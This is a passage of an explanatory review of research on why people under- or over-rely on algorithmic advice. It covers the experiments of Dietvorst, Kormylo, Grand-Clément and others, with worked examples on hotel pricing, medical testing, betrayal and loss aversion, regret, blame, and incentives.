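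In the researchers' model, managers know about the exaggeration and allow for it. The designer then can't stop exaggerating, because a manager who has learned that 12% means 10% will take an honest 10% to mean about 8.3% and be even less likely to act. Managers who copy the exaggerated recommendation to save effort end up with a slightly wrong price.

Garcia and colleagues estimate that the algorithm inflates the changes it recommends by a factor of 1.2 on average, and by between 1.05 and 1.5 at individual hotels. They did not have access to the company's algorithm, so they inferred the factor from how managers responded, assuming that the designer chooses the exaggeration that serves the company best. Some of the 0.72% figure arises instead because managers mostly type in their own price when they have private information that contradicts the recommendation.

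Managers' decisions reduced the losses from wrong prices by only 1% to 2% compared with never changing a price. The researchers calculated that letting the algorithm set prices directly would reduce the losses by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of the gain would come from changing prices more often, and the rest would come equally from removing the exaggeration and from processing information without effort.

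These figures come from a model because no hotel in the study provided its prices. Automation would also discard managers' private information, which the researchers estimate could be very precise. They still calculate that automation would do better, because managers rarely take the time to use what they know.

### Advice for people who will follow only part of it

A designer can allow for partial adherence without exaggerating, by choosing recommendations that still work when people follow only some of them. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2024) mathematically model a person who follows each recommendation with some probability and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Most recommendation systems calculate the best decisions as if people always complied, but the best advice for someone who complies only sometimes can be different.

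Suppose a clinic's usual treatment gives patients an average health score of 60. A model can recommend one of two alternatives, and doctors follow each step of a recommendation half the time.

| Recommendation | Score if the doctor follows it fully | Average score at 50% adherence |
|---|---|---|
| A strong drug, then a blood test and a new dose a week later | 100 | 55 |
| A milder drug with no follow-up | 75 | 67.5 |

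Half the patients never start the strong drug and score 60, a quarter get both steps and score 100, and a quarter score 0 because the doctor prescribes the drug but skips the second step. The average is 55, so the ideal plan does worse than no advice, and the milder drug does better than both. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that ignoring partial adherence can make results arbitrarily worse than they would be without the recommendations.

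This method needs good estimates of how often people comply and what they do when they don't. It also simplifies by assuming that the probability of compliance is fixed. The hotel managers followed large changes more often than small ones, and a doctor with private information may have a good reason to skip a step.

### Late or missing feedback

People who wrongly distrust a model can correct their view if they see how its recommendations turn out. In the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants saw the true answer right after each forecast. Outside the laboratory, people may learn the outcome much later or never. A loan officer who rejects an applicant the model approved will not learn whether that person would have repaid, and a hotel manager who keeps the old price will not learn how many rooms the recommended price would have sold.

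De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You? You May Never Know*, model a person who supervises a machine over many similar cases, such as decisions about whether to perform a biopsy. The person starts with a belief about how good the machine is and updates it when they learn whether it was right. Because the stakes are high, they choose whatever seems best for each case and do not experiment to learn. They learn whether the machine was right only if they act, because only a biopsy reveals whether the patient had cancer. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

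A simplified example shows how learning can stop. Suppose a machine recommends biopsies for certain patients whom a doctor would not biopsy. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the machine is good and right about 90% of these patients, and a 70% chance that it is poor and right about 30% of them. By her estimate, the machine's advice is right with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 48%. She thinks her own judgement is slightly more likely to be right, so she does not order the biopsy.

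| What the doctor does | What she learns | Her new belief that the machine is good |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides the machine | Nothing | 30% |
| Follows it and finds cancer | It was right | 56% |
| Follows it and finds none | It was wrong | 6% |

If she keeps overriding the machine, her belief in it stays at 30%, however good it is. A single biopsy that found cancer would raise her estimate of its accuracy on these patients from 48% to about 64%, and she would follow it the next time. But she has no reason to order a biopsy she thinks is probably unnecessary.

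In the full model, the doctor can act and learn something, yet still fail to learn whether the machine is better. De Véricourt and Gurkan identify conditions in which the person hesitates forever, regularly overruling the machine but never ignoring it completely. In other conditions, the person may become convinced that the machine is better when it is not. Neither outcome requires a dislike of algorithms or an error in reasoning about the evidence the person sees.

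The example also suggests why a doctor can notice the machine's false alarms more easily than her own wrong overrides. When she follows a recommendation and the biopsy finds nothing, she sees the machine's mistake within days. When she overrides a correct recommendation, the cancer may be found a year later, perhaps at another hospital, and she may never connect it with the alert.

Institutions can provide some of the missing feedback. A hospital can record each override and match it with the patient's later diagnosis, so that doctors learn about cases they would otherwise have forgotten. A hotel can charge the recommended price on a few randomly chosen dates and compare the revenue with that of other dates. The comparison has to run until the guests arrive, because a higher price can reduce bookings this week but bring in more money by then.

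## Emotion: loss, regret and betrayal

A person can believe that a recommendation is probably right and still hesitate because of how they would feel if it turned out wrong. They may fear losing money they already have, regretting their choice, or finding out that the adviser was serving someone else. These feelings are about the decision itself, unlike incidental emotions, which come from something unrelated, such as an argument at home or an upsetting film.

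Emotions unrelated to a decision can change how people deal with risk, though the effect is unclear. In an experiment by Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2024), *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, each participant watched a nature documentary, a frightening scene from *The Shining*, or old news reports about a fatal disease linked to infected beef. They then priced a lottery with a 50% chance of winning £12 and another with unknown odds. The frightening scene and the news reports both changed these prices, but only among men. The effect was stronger for the news reports and for the lottery with unknown odds. The scene from *The Shining* made people more afraid, but the amount of fear they reported was unrelated to the prices they gave.

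The lotteries involved no adviser, so the experiment shows at most that moods could matter for advice about uncertain outcomes. Lammert (2025) addresses AI more directly in *Can AI Regulate Your Emotions?*, arguing that anger is common when people use technology, lowers their trust, and can keep them from understanding an AI's explanations. Lammert's experiment tested how explanations affect emotional users' trust and reliance, and whether it helps to prompt those users to reinterpret the situation so that it feels different (reappraisal). Earlier research on such prompts suggests that they can reduce the influence of emotion without making decisions rational.

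Lammert presents the results as a foundation for further research. Even a clear rise in reliance would not show whether calmer users had become better at telling good advice from bad. Lammert's dissertation, *Human Factors in XAI* (2025), proposes "emotional alignment" as a way to enhance reliance, but more reliance is an improvement only where people rely on the system too little.

### Betrayal by an adviser

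Betrayal aversion is a strong dislike of having one's trust violated, beyond any dislike of the money or safety lost. *A Jagged Little Pill*, a doctoral dissertation (Kormylo, 2023), describes an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff in which people chose between two air bags. With the first, a driver in a serious crash had a 2% chance of dying. With the second, the driver had a 1% chance of dying, plus a 0.01% chance of being killed by the air bag itself. Only 32.6% chose the second, although it cut the total risk almost in half.

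The difficulty in studying betrayal is that it usually costs money too, so a person who avoids a dishonest adviser may simply be avoiding a loss. A simple formula separates the two:

value of using the adviser = extra money earned on average − (chance of betrayal × pain of betrayal).

Suppose an adviser earns a client $1 more on average than the client would earn alone, even after allowing for a 5% chance that the adviser acts in their own interest. If the client would pay $30 to avoid the pain of being betrayed, a 5% chance of that pain is equivalent to losing $1.50, so the client does better without the adviser. If the 5% chance were instead of an honest mistake that cost the same amount, there would be no betrayal, and the client should use the adviser. An experimenter can therefore measure betrayal aversion by comparing how people respond to the two risks.

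Kormylo ran an investment game with 275 online workers, a study that also appeared in a journal as *Till Tech Do Us Part* (Kormylo and colleagues, 2025). In each of 40 rounds, participants either decided how much to invest in a risky asset or let an adviser decide. Some participants had a business student as their adviser, whom they met on a video call, and others had an algorithm. Both gave the same advice, because the student submitted the algorithm's recommendations. In a trial run, this advice had earned 65% more than volunteers' own choices.

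After ten rounds, some participants read that the adviser would occasionally over-invest on purpose, even when it was unclear whether the market was good. Others read that the adviser would occasionally make an accidental error, and the rest got no warning.

| Warning | Used the human adviser | Used the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% of rounds | 40.6% of rounds |
| Accidental errors | 45.2% | 48.9% |
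| Deliberate over-investment | 29.1% | 46.2% |

The warning about deliberate over-investment cut use of the human adviser by 16 percentage points, while the warning about errors made no difference. Participants also reported more fear of feeling betrayed by the human. Neither warning reduced use of the algorithm.

This comparison isolates betrayal only if participants thought that deliberate over-investment and accidental error would cost them about the same, and they might have expected deliberate over-investment to cost more. People with the algorithm read the same warning and kept using the algorithm, so the warning alone did not convince people that the advice had become worse. But participants could still have believed that a self-interested person would cheat more often, or by more, than a program would.

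People who read about deliberate over-investment by a human adviser earned $2.15 less than the $10.29 average of those who read no warning. The paper's headline figure of a 20% loss comes from this difference. The estimate is imprecise, and a difference this large could arise by chance about 7% of the time. People who read that the human might make errors earned $1.50 less than those who read no warning, although both groups used the adviser equally often. Some of the gap in earnings may therefore have causes other than avoiding the adviser.

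Kormylo repeated the experiment with 123 students and a different human adviser, in a laboratory that forbids deceiving participants. The warning cut use of the human adviser by about 12 points, but this is weaker evidence on its own because only 48 students had a human adviser. The warning also lowered those students' earnings by $2.13, or about 11%. It again did not reduce use of the algorithm, and the difference between human and algorithm was statistically reliable in both experiments. The finding that betrayal aversion applied to the human and not the algorithm is therefore better supported than the 20% figure.

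Kormylo had expected people to feel some betrayal aversion towards algorithms, partly because people had shown it towards air bags. One possible reason they did not is that an air bag is supposed to protect a person's life, while the algorithm in the game managed a few dollars. People might still feel it towards a model that recommends medical treatment. Use of the algorithm in the game also seemed to dip just after the warning and recover within about ten rounds, so people who consult a system only once could react differently.

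People can also limit the pain of betrayal by not finding out about it. *Harnessing the Benefits of Betrayal Aversion* reports a laboratory experiment on this kind of avoidance, and suggests that many successful institutions let people avoid the painful details of a failed exchange. An investor who never reads their statements avoids discovering a betrayal, but also loses the feedback needed to judge the adviser.

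### Fear of loss

Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. A loss-averse person might refuse a coin toss that would win them $150 or lose them $100. Whether an outcome counts as a loss depends on a reference point, which is usually what the person already has. *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?* (Bizer, Filiz and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 607 estimates which found that losses weigh on average about twice as much as gains.

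This suggests that describing a better model's advantage as avoiding a loss could encourage people to use it. In *Humans' Use of AI Assistance* (Bockstedt and Buckman, 2025), participants could delegate a task to a human or an AI. When they earned money for good performance, they strongly preferred the human, even after seeing evidence that the AI did better. When they started with the money and lost some of it for poor performance, they chose the human and the AI at similar rates. The result held for simpler and harder tasks and for smaller and larger payments. Bockstedt and Buckman found evidence that the threat of loss made people more aware of their situation, which could have led them to compare the assistants more carefully.

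Loss framing removed the bias towards the human, but people still under-relied on the better assistant, choosing it only about half the time.

Bizer and colleagues found the opposite effect, also with real money. They gave 200 German students a tedious coding task, then had them choose either an algorithm or a human expert to make an investment decision for them. Half of the students received €5 in cash for the coding task and could lose €3 of it. The other half received €2 and could gain €3. The students knew that the algorithm had a 70% chance of the better result and the expert 60%. Both groups therefore faced the same odds of ending up with €2 or €5. The share who chose the expert was 9% among students who could gain €3 and 23% among those who could lose it.

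Loss aversion alone predicts the reverse. If losses count double, the algorithm's advantage feels twice as large when there is something to lose:

| | Algorithm | Expert | Algorithm's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance to gain €3 | 0.7 × 3 = 2.10 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.80 | 0.30 |
| Risk of losing €3, counted double | −0.3 × 6 = −1.80 | −0.4 × 6 = −2.40 | 0.60 |

Bizer and colleagues suggest that people turn to humans when the consequences seem more serious, and that a possible loss seems more serious than a possible gain. They cite earlier experiments in which algorithm aversion was more common in more serious decisions. If they are right, a threat of loss has two opposing effects. It favours the more accurate adviser by making accuracy more valuable, but it also favours the human by making the decision feel more serious. The first effect may have been stronger in Bockstedt and Buckman's experiments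 because most people there initially preferred the human, so closer attention to the evidence could change many minds. In the German experiment, 91% already chose the algorithm when they stood to gain, so few people were left to switch to it.

That explanation needs a direct test, and other results don't show whether it is right. Bizer and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2023) in which the difference between gains and losses affected people's trust in human recommendations but not in a computer's. Gurney, Miller and Pynadath studied more complex choices made with an AI helper and found that some participants, particularly those facing losses, trusted it too much and did worse as a result. Loss framing might therefore reduce under-reliance in one setting and cause over-reliance in another.

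Employers have another reason to be cautious about paying people this way. Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025), in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, randomly assigned 294 car dealerships to receive sales bonuses either afterwards or in advance, to be returned if they missed their targets. The estimates are somewhat imprecise, but they strongly indicate that paying in advance did substantial harm. A company that used the same method to make staff follow a model could lose more in ordinary performance than it gained in adherence.

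A recommendation can also create a loss by becoming the reference point. Suppose a doctor has private information that makes overriding a model the right choice 60% of the time. A wrong decision harms the patient by 10 units either way, but the doctor feels a wrong override twice as strongly, because following the model would have avoided the harm. The expected loss from following is 0.6 × 10 = 6, while the expected loss from overriding feels like 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the doctor follows advice that is probably wrong. Fear of blame could have the same effect.

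### Regret and disappointment

Regret comes from comparing an outcome with what a different choice would have brought, whereas disappointment comes from comparing it with what better luck would have brought. An investor who ignores good advice and loses money may regret the choice, but one who makes a sensible investment just before a market crash may feel only disappointment. Economists have argued since the 1980s that people anticipate regret and will give up some expected gain to avoid it.

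Regret can discourage people from following a model if they feel it more strongly after an unusual choice. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and the usual method 60%. A mistake causes a loss of 10, plus 5 in regret if the person made it by departing from normal practice. If using the model is unusual, its expected loss is 0.3 × 15, or 4.5, compared with 0.4 × 10, or 4, for the usual method, so the person avoids the model even though it is more accurate. Once using the model is normal, the expected loss is 3 for using it and 6 for rejecting it.

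Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, tested part of this idea with 245 people in Britain. Participants imagined being new employees at a consulting firm who had to write a market report. They could ask an AI tool or a senior analyst for help, and they had seen which of these their colleagues or their manager normally used. They then read which one they had chosen and that a client had complained about the report, and rated their regret from 1 to 5.

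Going against normal practice raised regret by about 0.25 points, and choosing the AI over the analyst raised it by about 0.89. Regret was about 1.1 points higher after using the AI than after asking the analyst when asking the analyst was normal, and about 0.6 points higher when using the AI was normal. Whether participants had observed colleagues or a manager made no reliable difference. Earlier experiments by Bogard and Shu (2022), which included medical decisions and sports bets, found a stronger effect, in which people preferred the algorithm once it was the normal choice.

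Some of this regret may reflect a judgement about quality. Participants never learned what the other source would have produced, so they had to imagine it, and many said an expert would have done better. Someone who believes a senior analyst writes better market reports than a chatbot will regret asking the chatbot, whatever they feel about technology. If so, better evidence of the tool's quality might reduce regret more than examples set by colleagues.

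In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska told participants what would have happened if they had chosen differently, and found no overall difference in regret between algorithmic and expert advice. The 212 Polish-speaking participants imagined buying airline tickets, a winter jacket and shares, always with a bad outcome. Some followed wrong advice and others rejected correct advice. The researchers predicted that people who followed wrong advice would feel more regret if it came from an expert, more disappointment if it came from an algorithm, and less willingness to use an algorithm again.

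| After following wrong advice (1 to 5) | From an algorithm | From an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 4.10 | 3.96 |
| Disappointment | 3.47 | 3.71 |
| Willingness to use the source again | 1.86 | 2.04 |

All three differences could be due to chance, and the first two go in the opposite direction from the prediction. Across all the stories combined, people were somewhat more willing to return to an expert than to an algorithm (3.00 against 2.71), so they generally preferred experts but did not clearly punish the algorithm more for its mistake.

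People who had rejected right advice rated their willingness to use the source again at 3.75, while people who had followed wrong advice rated it at 1.95, by far the largest difference. The simplest explanation is that participants wanted to return to advisers who had been right. But the advice was always wrong for people who followed it and right for people who rejected it, so the experiment can't show whether following it also mattered.

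These null results do not rule out a difference in how people feel after bad advice from the two kinds of adviser. Each emotion score averaged two questions whose answers agreed poorly, which makes real differences harder to detect. Neither study asked participants to make a decision themselves, so the results show how people think they would feel after a bad outcome, but not whether expecting to feel that way stops anyone from following a recommendation. Ratings can be a poor guide to behaviour, as in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues.

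### The reassurance of a human adviser

A human adviser can make the same advice feel safer. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me*, a field experiment by Yang and colleagues (2025) at a financial advice service. Customers were more likely to take up AI-based investment advice when a human adviser was involved, especially for riskier investments. The human did not make the advice worse, and the effect did not come from customers expecting better advice from a human and an AI together. Yang and colleagues conclude that the human's involvement built trust by making the advice more emotionally appealing.

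Customers benefited because the advice was worth following. But if reassurance works through feeling rather than the quality of the advice, it should also make people more likely to follow poor advice. The same problem applies to other cues of this kind. Schanke and colleagues (2024) found that people in an investment game trusted an AI agent more when it spoke in a copy of their own voice, though a copied voice carries no information about whether an investment is sound. Telling them that it was an AI did not weaken the effect.

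Human involvement raised uptake in the field experiment, whereas the warning about self-interest reduced use of the human's advice in Kormylo's game. The two results are compatible, because a human adviser can reassure a client but can also betray them. Without the warning, participants in the game used the human and the algorithm about equally often, so the human offered little extra reassurance. The game's stakes were only a few dollars, whereas customers in the field experiment were investing their own savings and responded most to the human when the investment was risky. A human adviser may therefore help most when a customer is nervous about the outcome, and an algorithm when the customer suspects the adviser's motives.

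A bank whose staff earn commission might decide to offer advice through an algorithm. That would calm customers' suspicions without removing the conflict of interest, because a company can design an algorithm to recommend its own products. In Kormylo's game, people were right to keep using the algorithm after the warning, since it still earned more on average than their own choices. If a real algorithm's bias cost customers more than its skill earned them, the same lack of worry would lead them to follow bad advice.

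## Control over the output, blame and pay

An organisation that wants its staff to use a good model can let them alter the model's output, and it can decide how to treat mistakes and what to pay for.

Pooled experiments suggest that deliberate attempts to reduce algorithm aversion have a modest effect. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting in which people meet the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55. Capogrosso and colleagues think the most promising of these are telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms. Field evidence also suggests that other people's behaviour matters. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2023), summarised in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on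 the Human-Algorithm Connection*, ride-hailing drivers were less likely to follow an algorithm's advice on where to go when other drivers were doing something else.

The larger effect of changing the setting comes from comparing separate experiments, so it may partly reflect easier tasks or different participants. The pooled figure measures only how far aversion fell, not whether decisions improved.

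### The right to adjust a forecast

The best-known remedy for algorithm aversion is to let people change the algorithm's output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast the percentile ranks of 20 real school students on a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and knew that a statistical model using the same facts was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before forecasting, they chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. A second experiment repeated this with the airline task from the researchers' earlier work, and a third returned to the test scores with tighter limits on changes to the model's forecasts.

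| Experiment | What people could do to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, 288 people in a laboratory | Nothing | 32% |
| | Move each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| | Replace 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Airline passengers, 1,040 people online | Nothing | 47% |
| | Move each by up to 5 ranks | 75% |
| | Replace 10 of the 20 | 77% |
| Test scores, 816 people online | Nothing | 47% |
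| | Move each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| | Move each by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| | Move each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

Letting people change the model's forecasts by only 2 percentiles instead of 10 made no detectable difference to how many chose the model. One reason may be that people did not want to change the forecasts much. Those who could move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 5.0 on average, those with a limit of 5 moved it by 2.6, and those with a limit of 2 moved it by 1.3. Each participant also saw only one limit, so nobody could be disappointed at getting 2 percentiles instead of 10. The researchers concluded that people want some control but care little how much, at least for limits between 2 and 10 percentiles.

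In a fourth experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts using a method the researchers assigned, learned how far off they were, and then chose a method for ten more. People who had to use the model unchanged became less satisfied and less confident after seeing the errors. People who could adjust it showed no such drop, although their forecasts were no more accurate. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model used its forecasts unaltered every time, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to.

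Control therefore prevented the loss of confidence that Dietvorst and colleagues had found in people who watched a model make mistakes. This helps if the model is good, but control might also keep people using a poor model for longer, when its errors ought to put them off.

### What an adjustment costs and what it gains

Letting people adjust a model brings in more users, but their changes may make its forecasts worse. The net effect on average error is

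error saved = (extra share who use the model) × (people's own error − model's error) − (total share who use the model) × (error that their changes add).

In the third experiment, letting people adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles raised use of the model from 47% to 71%. In the fourth, people who chose to rely on themselves missed by 24.5 percentiles, and those who used the model unchanged missed by 18.2, a gap of 6.3. With that gap, the 24-point rise in use would reduce the average error by 1.5 percentiles (0.24 × 6.3). People's adjustments would have to add more than 2.1 percentiles to the model's error to cancel that gain (0.71 × 2.1 = 1.5).

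People who chose to adjust the model's output by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles, about the same as the unaltered model. People who chose to use the model with no limit on their changes missed by 20.25, which is 2.05 more than the model alone and enough to remove almost all the gain from using it.

A tight limit on adjustments is safe even if people adjust badly. With a limit of 2 percentiles, people moved forecasts by 1.33 on average, so their changes could have added at most 1.33 to the average error. The extra users reduce the overall error by 1.3 percentiles (0.21 × 6.3), while the adjustments add at most 0.9 (0.68 × 1.33). This estimate combines two experiments, and it would exaggerate the gain if the people who relied on themselves were more careless forecasters.

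Limiting the number of changes worked less well than limiting their size. In the airline experiment, one group could replace 10 of the model's 20 forecasts. In this group, 77% of people chose the model, but the group was no more accurate than the one that could change nothing. Those who used the model moved the forecasts they could replace by about 4.2 ranks, almost as much as the model's own error of 4.3 ranks.

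A limit on the size of adjustments suits people who have no information beyond what the model uses. A shop manager who knows about a festival may need to raise a forecast by 20, and a limit of 2 would waste that knowledge. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey cite a study of supply-chain companies by Fildes and colleagues (2009), in which experts' large adjustments, which a limit would have blocked, reduced error, while their small ones did not help.

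Another design lets people choose freely among options that are all nearly as good as the best one. According to the special-issue introduction, Lian and colleagues (2025) built such a tool for San Francisco's school district, where officials explored thousands of near-optimal timetables for school start times. The district adopted a new schedule that saves $5 million a year. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear what officials would have done with a single recommended timetable, but letting them choose could do little harm because the tool had already removed the bad options.

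In the forecasting experiments, people chose whether to use the model before seeing any of its forecasts. Being allowed to adjust the forecasts therefore made people more willing to use the model as a whole, but could not have made them favour its better forecasts. The model also beat the participants every time. If a model is less accurate than its users, the first term of the formula turns negative, and each extra user adds error. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey say they can't be sure that people would accept a much less accurate model on the same terms.

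### Adopting an algorithm and then overriding it

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) found the same rise in adoption in a very different task in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*. Their 300 participants played sellers in pairs, and in each round the seller with the lower price won all the customers. Customers would pay up to 4, so the pair earned most if both charged 4. Some participants could use an algorithm that had learned to keep prices at 4. It charged 4 until the other seller undercut it, then charged 1 until both sellers charged 1 in the same round, and then returned to 4.

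People adopted the algorithm 53% of the time when it would set every price, and 82% of the time when they could override each price. But they often overrode it. When the algorithm recommended 4, people followed it in only 50% to 79% of cases, depending on the game. When it recommended 1, they charged more in 32% to 43% of cases, which delayed the return to 4. Sellers earned 120 each per round when both had let the algorithm set every price, and about 69 when both had adopted it but could override it.

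By the last of five games, the average market price was about 3.1 among people with no algorithm, 2.7 among those who could hand their pricing over to one, and 2.2 among those who could override its prices. Lower prices benefit customers, but the sellers were trying to earn more, and they did worse with an algorithm than without one.

Normann and colleagues see this partly as aversion to specific advice among people who accept the algorithm in general. Sellers may also override the algorithm because they are tempted to undercut a rival, a motive that people forecasting test scores don't have. The algorithm's plan also works only if people follow all of it, just as the strong drug harms patients whose doctor skips the second step. For advice of that kind, the number of people who adopt the tool is a poor measure of whether they benefit from it, and an unlimited right to override can do more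 harm than good.

### Trading control for better results

People readily give up control when they can see that doing so brings better results. In *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025), participants compared descriptions of a human expert and an algorithm. Each either decided for the participant or left the participant the final say, and each offered either good or poor results. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

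| Setting | Participants | Effect of better results from the algorithm | Effect of a final say over the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment, with a 3% or 21% return | 211 | +2.4 points | +0.5 points |
| Investment of a real £1, with the same returns | 210 | +2.0 points | No reliable effect |
| Imagined dating service, 75% or 95% accurate | 210 | +1.3 points | +1.7 points |

Control over the human expert mattered about as much as control over the algorithm in each setting, so people's desire for control was not specific to algorithms. People slightly preferred the human in the dating study and showed no reliable preference in the other two.

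These results are compatible with the forecasting experiments. A final say matters little to someone who has just read that the algorithm returns 21% and the expert 3%, since a veto could only reduce the gain. The forecasters knew how large the model's errors were but not how large their own would be, so they could reasonably hope to improve on its forecasts. People choosing a date know things about their own taste that no accuracy figure covers. Control may therefore be most persuasive when people believe, rightly or wrongly, that they have something to add.

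### Errors made against a recommendation

People who control a decision are accountable for the result. If someone overrides a model and turns out to be wrong, a record can show that the mistake was avoidable. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models decisions in which an error is worse for the decision-maker if it went against the recommendation, because of audits and public anger or because people measure losses relative to the recommended action.

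Take a doctor deciding whether to order a test. Let N be the harm of a needless test and M the harm of a missed disease. A doctor who cares only about the patient skips the test when the chance of disease is at most N / (N + M). Let X be the extra personal cost of missing a disease after the model recommended the test, and Y the extra personal cost of a needless test after the model advised against it. The cut-off then depends on the advice:

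- if the model recommends the test, N / (N + M + X);
- if the model advises against it, (N + Y) / (N + M + Y).

Suppose N is 1, M is 9, X is 10 and Y is 2.

| Recommendation | The doctor skips the test if the chance of disease is at most |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Test | 5% |
| Don't test | 25% |

The chance of disease here is the doctor's best estimate after considering the model's advice, so the rows differ only because of the personal penalty for going against the advice and being wrong. A patient with a 7% chance of disease gets a test, with an expected harm of 0.93 instead of 0.63 without it. A patient with a 20% chance goes without a test, with an expected harm of 1.8 instead of 0.8. In both cases the doctor has private information that justifies overriding the advice but does not act on it.

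McLaughlin and Spiess show that a designer can reduce this loss. If people are afraid to go against one of the recommendations, the model should give that recommendation less often. It can also give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, which returns the doctor's cut-off to 10%. Withholding a recommendation discards some of the model's information, but it does so in borderline cases, where that information is weakest and the doctor's own matters most. The remedy works only if the designer knows how large the extra penalties are and nobody blames the doctor for a mistake made without a recommendation.

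### How jurors judge a radiologist who overrules AI

In experiments, mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist culpable for missing an abnormality on a scan if AI had detected it, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* Telling jurors the AI's error rates reduced this effect. A team led by Grayson Baird at Brown University tested five versions of written malpractice cases on members of the public. One version left out AI, and the others varied whether the AI had detected the abnormality and whether jurors learned its error rates, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

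Error rates matter in court because jurors judge the radiologist after the outcome is known, when the AI looks obviously right. If nine in ten of the AI's alerts are false alarms, a radiologist who dismisses one is usually correct, but jurors won't know this unless someone tells them the error rate.

When and how often a radiologist looks at a scan also affects blame. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a later experiment in which a radiologist misses a bleed that the AI flagged, and the patient suffers brain damage. It reports results for 282 participants. When the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% of jurors said the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. When the radiologist looked both before and after seeing the AI's result, 53% said so.

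The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the second reading reduced the radiologist's legal risk from overriding the AI without improving accuracy. In practice, a second reading might also catch some errors, but this experiment could not show that. The cases were also presented in writing, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other.

Blame, like regret, can push people to override a model when usual practice sets the standard. Suppose colleagues routinely order a test and the model advises against it for a patient with a 7% chance of disease. If a doctor who misses a disease by departing from routine now bears the extra penalty of 10, the cut-off is 5% again, so the doctor orders the test, this time against good advice. The regret study by Kornowicz and colleagues is consistent with this, but it did not measure how other people would judge the choice.

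Some managers take advice partly to share the blame for bad decisions. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch ran an online experiment on why managers use human and algorithmic advice, and concluded that managers cared more about sharing responsibility than about making an accurate decision. Managers with that motive have little reason to check whether the advice is right.

A hospital or court that wants staff to follow a model's good advice and override its bad advice would have to treat wrongly following the model the same as wrongly overriding it. If it reviews only the overrides that went wrong, staff learn to follow the model regardless of what they know. Also reviewing cases in which they followed wrong advice would reduce that pressure.

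### Paying for accuracy

Paying people for accurate decisions gives them a reason to use a better model, but also a reason to try harder on their own. Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, in *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, cite experiments by Arkes and colleagues (1986) and Ashton (1990) in which pay undermined the benefits of an algorithm because people put in unproductive effort instead of relying on it.

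Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues found the opposite in their own experiment, reported in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2024). Almost 1,500 people estimated the nightly price of Airbnb apartments in Vienna. Some received a fixed sum, some were paid by accuracy, and some competed for a prize. Pay for accuracy and competition both made people spend longer on the task and rely more on the algorithm. After the first of ten apartments, pay for accuracy raised the weight people gave the advice by about 0.09, and competition raised it by 0.06 to 0.07.

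People were right to rely more on the algorithm, because its price predicted the true price far better than their own first estimates did. But they moved only a few points towards it and still gave it too little weight, so their final estimates were not reliably more accurate.

The researchers also told some participants that the algorithm incorporated the knowledge of five people familiar with the city's property market. This raised the weight on advice by about 0.05 among people on fixed pay and had almost no effect on people paid for accuracy. Perhaps those with money at stake had already found reasons to use the algorithm. The description was the same for every apartment, so it could not help anyone tell a good estimate from a bad one.

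Studies disagree about the effect of pay. *Trust in the machine*, a study of how personality and circumstances affect delegation to an algorithm, found that payment reduced delegation and full automation increased it. The automation result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people always want a say. The pay result may conflict with that of Greiner and colleagues because their study let people move part of the way towards the advice. Someone who is paid to be accurate can do that without giving up their own estimate, whereas delegating means giving it up completely.

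What an employer rewards may matter as much as the size of the reward. A bonus for accuracy rewards staff for overriding wrong recommendations as well as for following correct ones. A bonus for each recommendation accepted, or a target for the acceptance rate, also rewards them for following wrong ones. If a model is right in 70 of 100 cases and staff can spot 20 of its 30 errors, pay for accuracy encourages them to correct those 20 and get 90 cases right, while pay for acceptance encourages them to follow every recommendation and get only 70 right.

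## Models people can understand

An organisation can choose a model that staff can understand, in the hope that they will commit more readily to its advice if they can see where it comes from. *Epistemic Compression* (2026), which argues for simple models in high-stakes decisions, claims that people commit more readily to such models' advice and lose less trust in them after mistakes. In most experiments testing this idea, people followed an understandable model about as often as an opaque one, and in some they followed it less.

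### The same price with and without the formula

An interpretable model is one whose whole working a person can inspect and follow. This goes further than telling people which inputs a model uses, and it differs from an explanation, which gives reasons for one particular recommendation. The simplest kind multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results. For apartments in one part of New York, such a model might be

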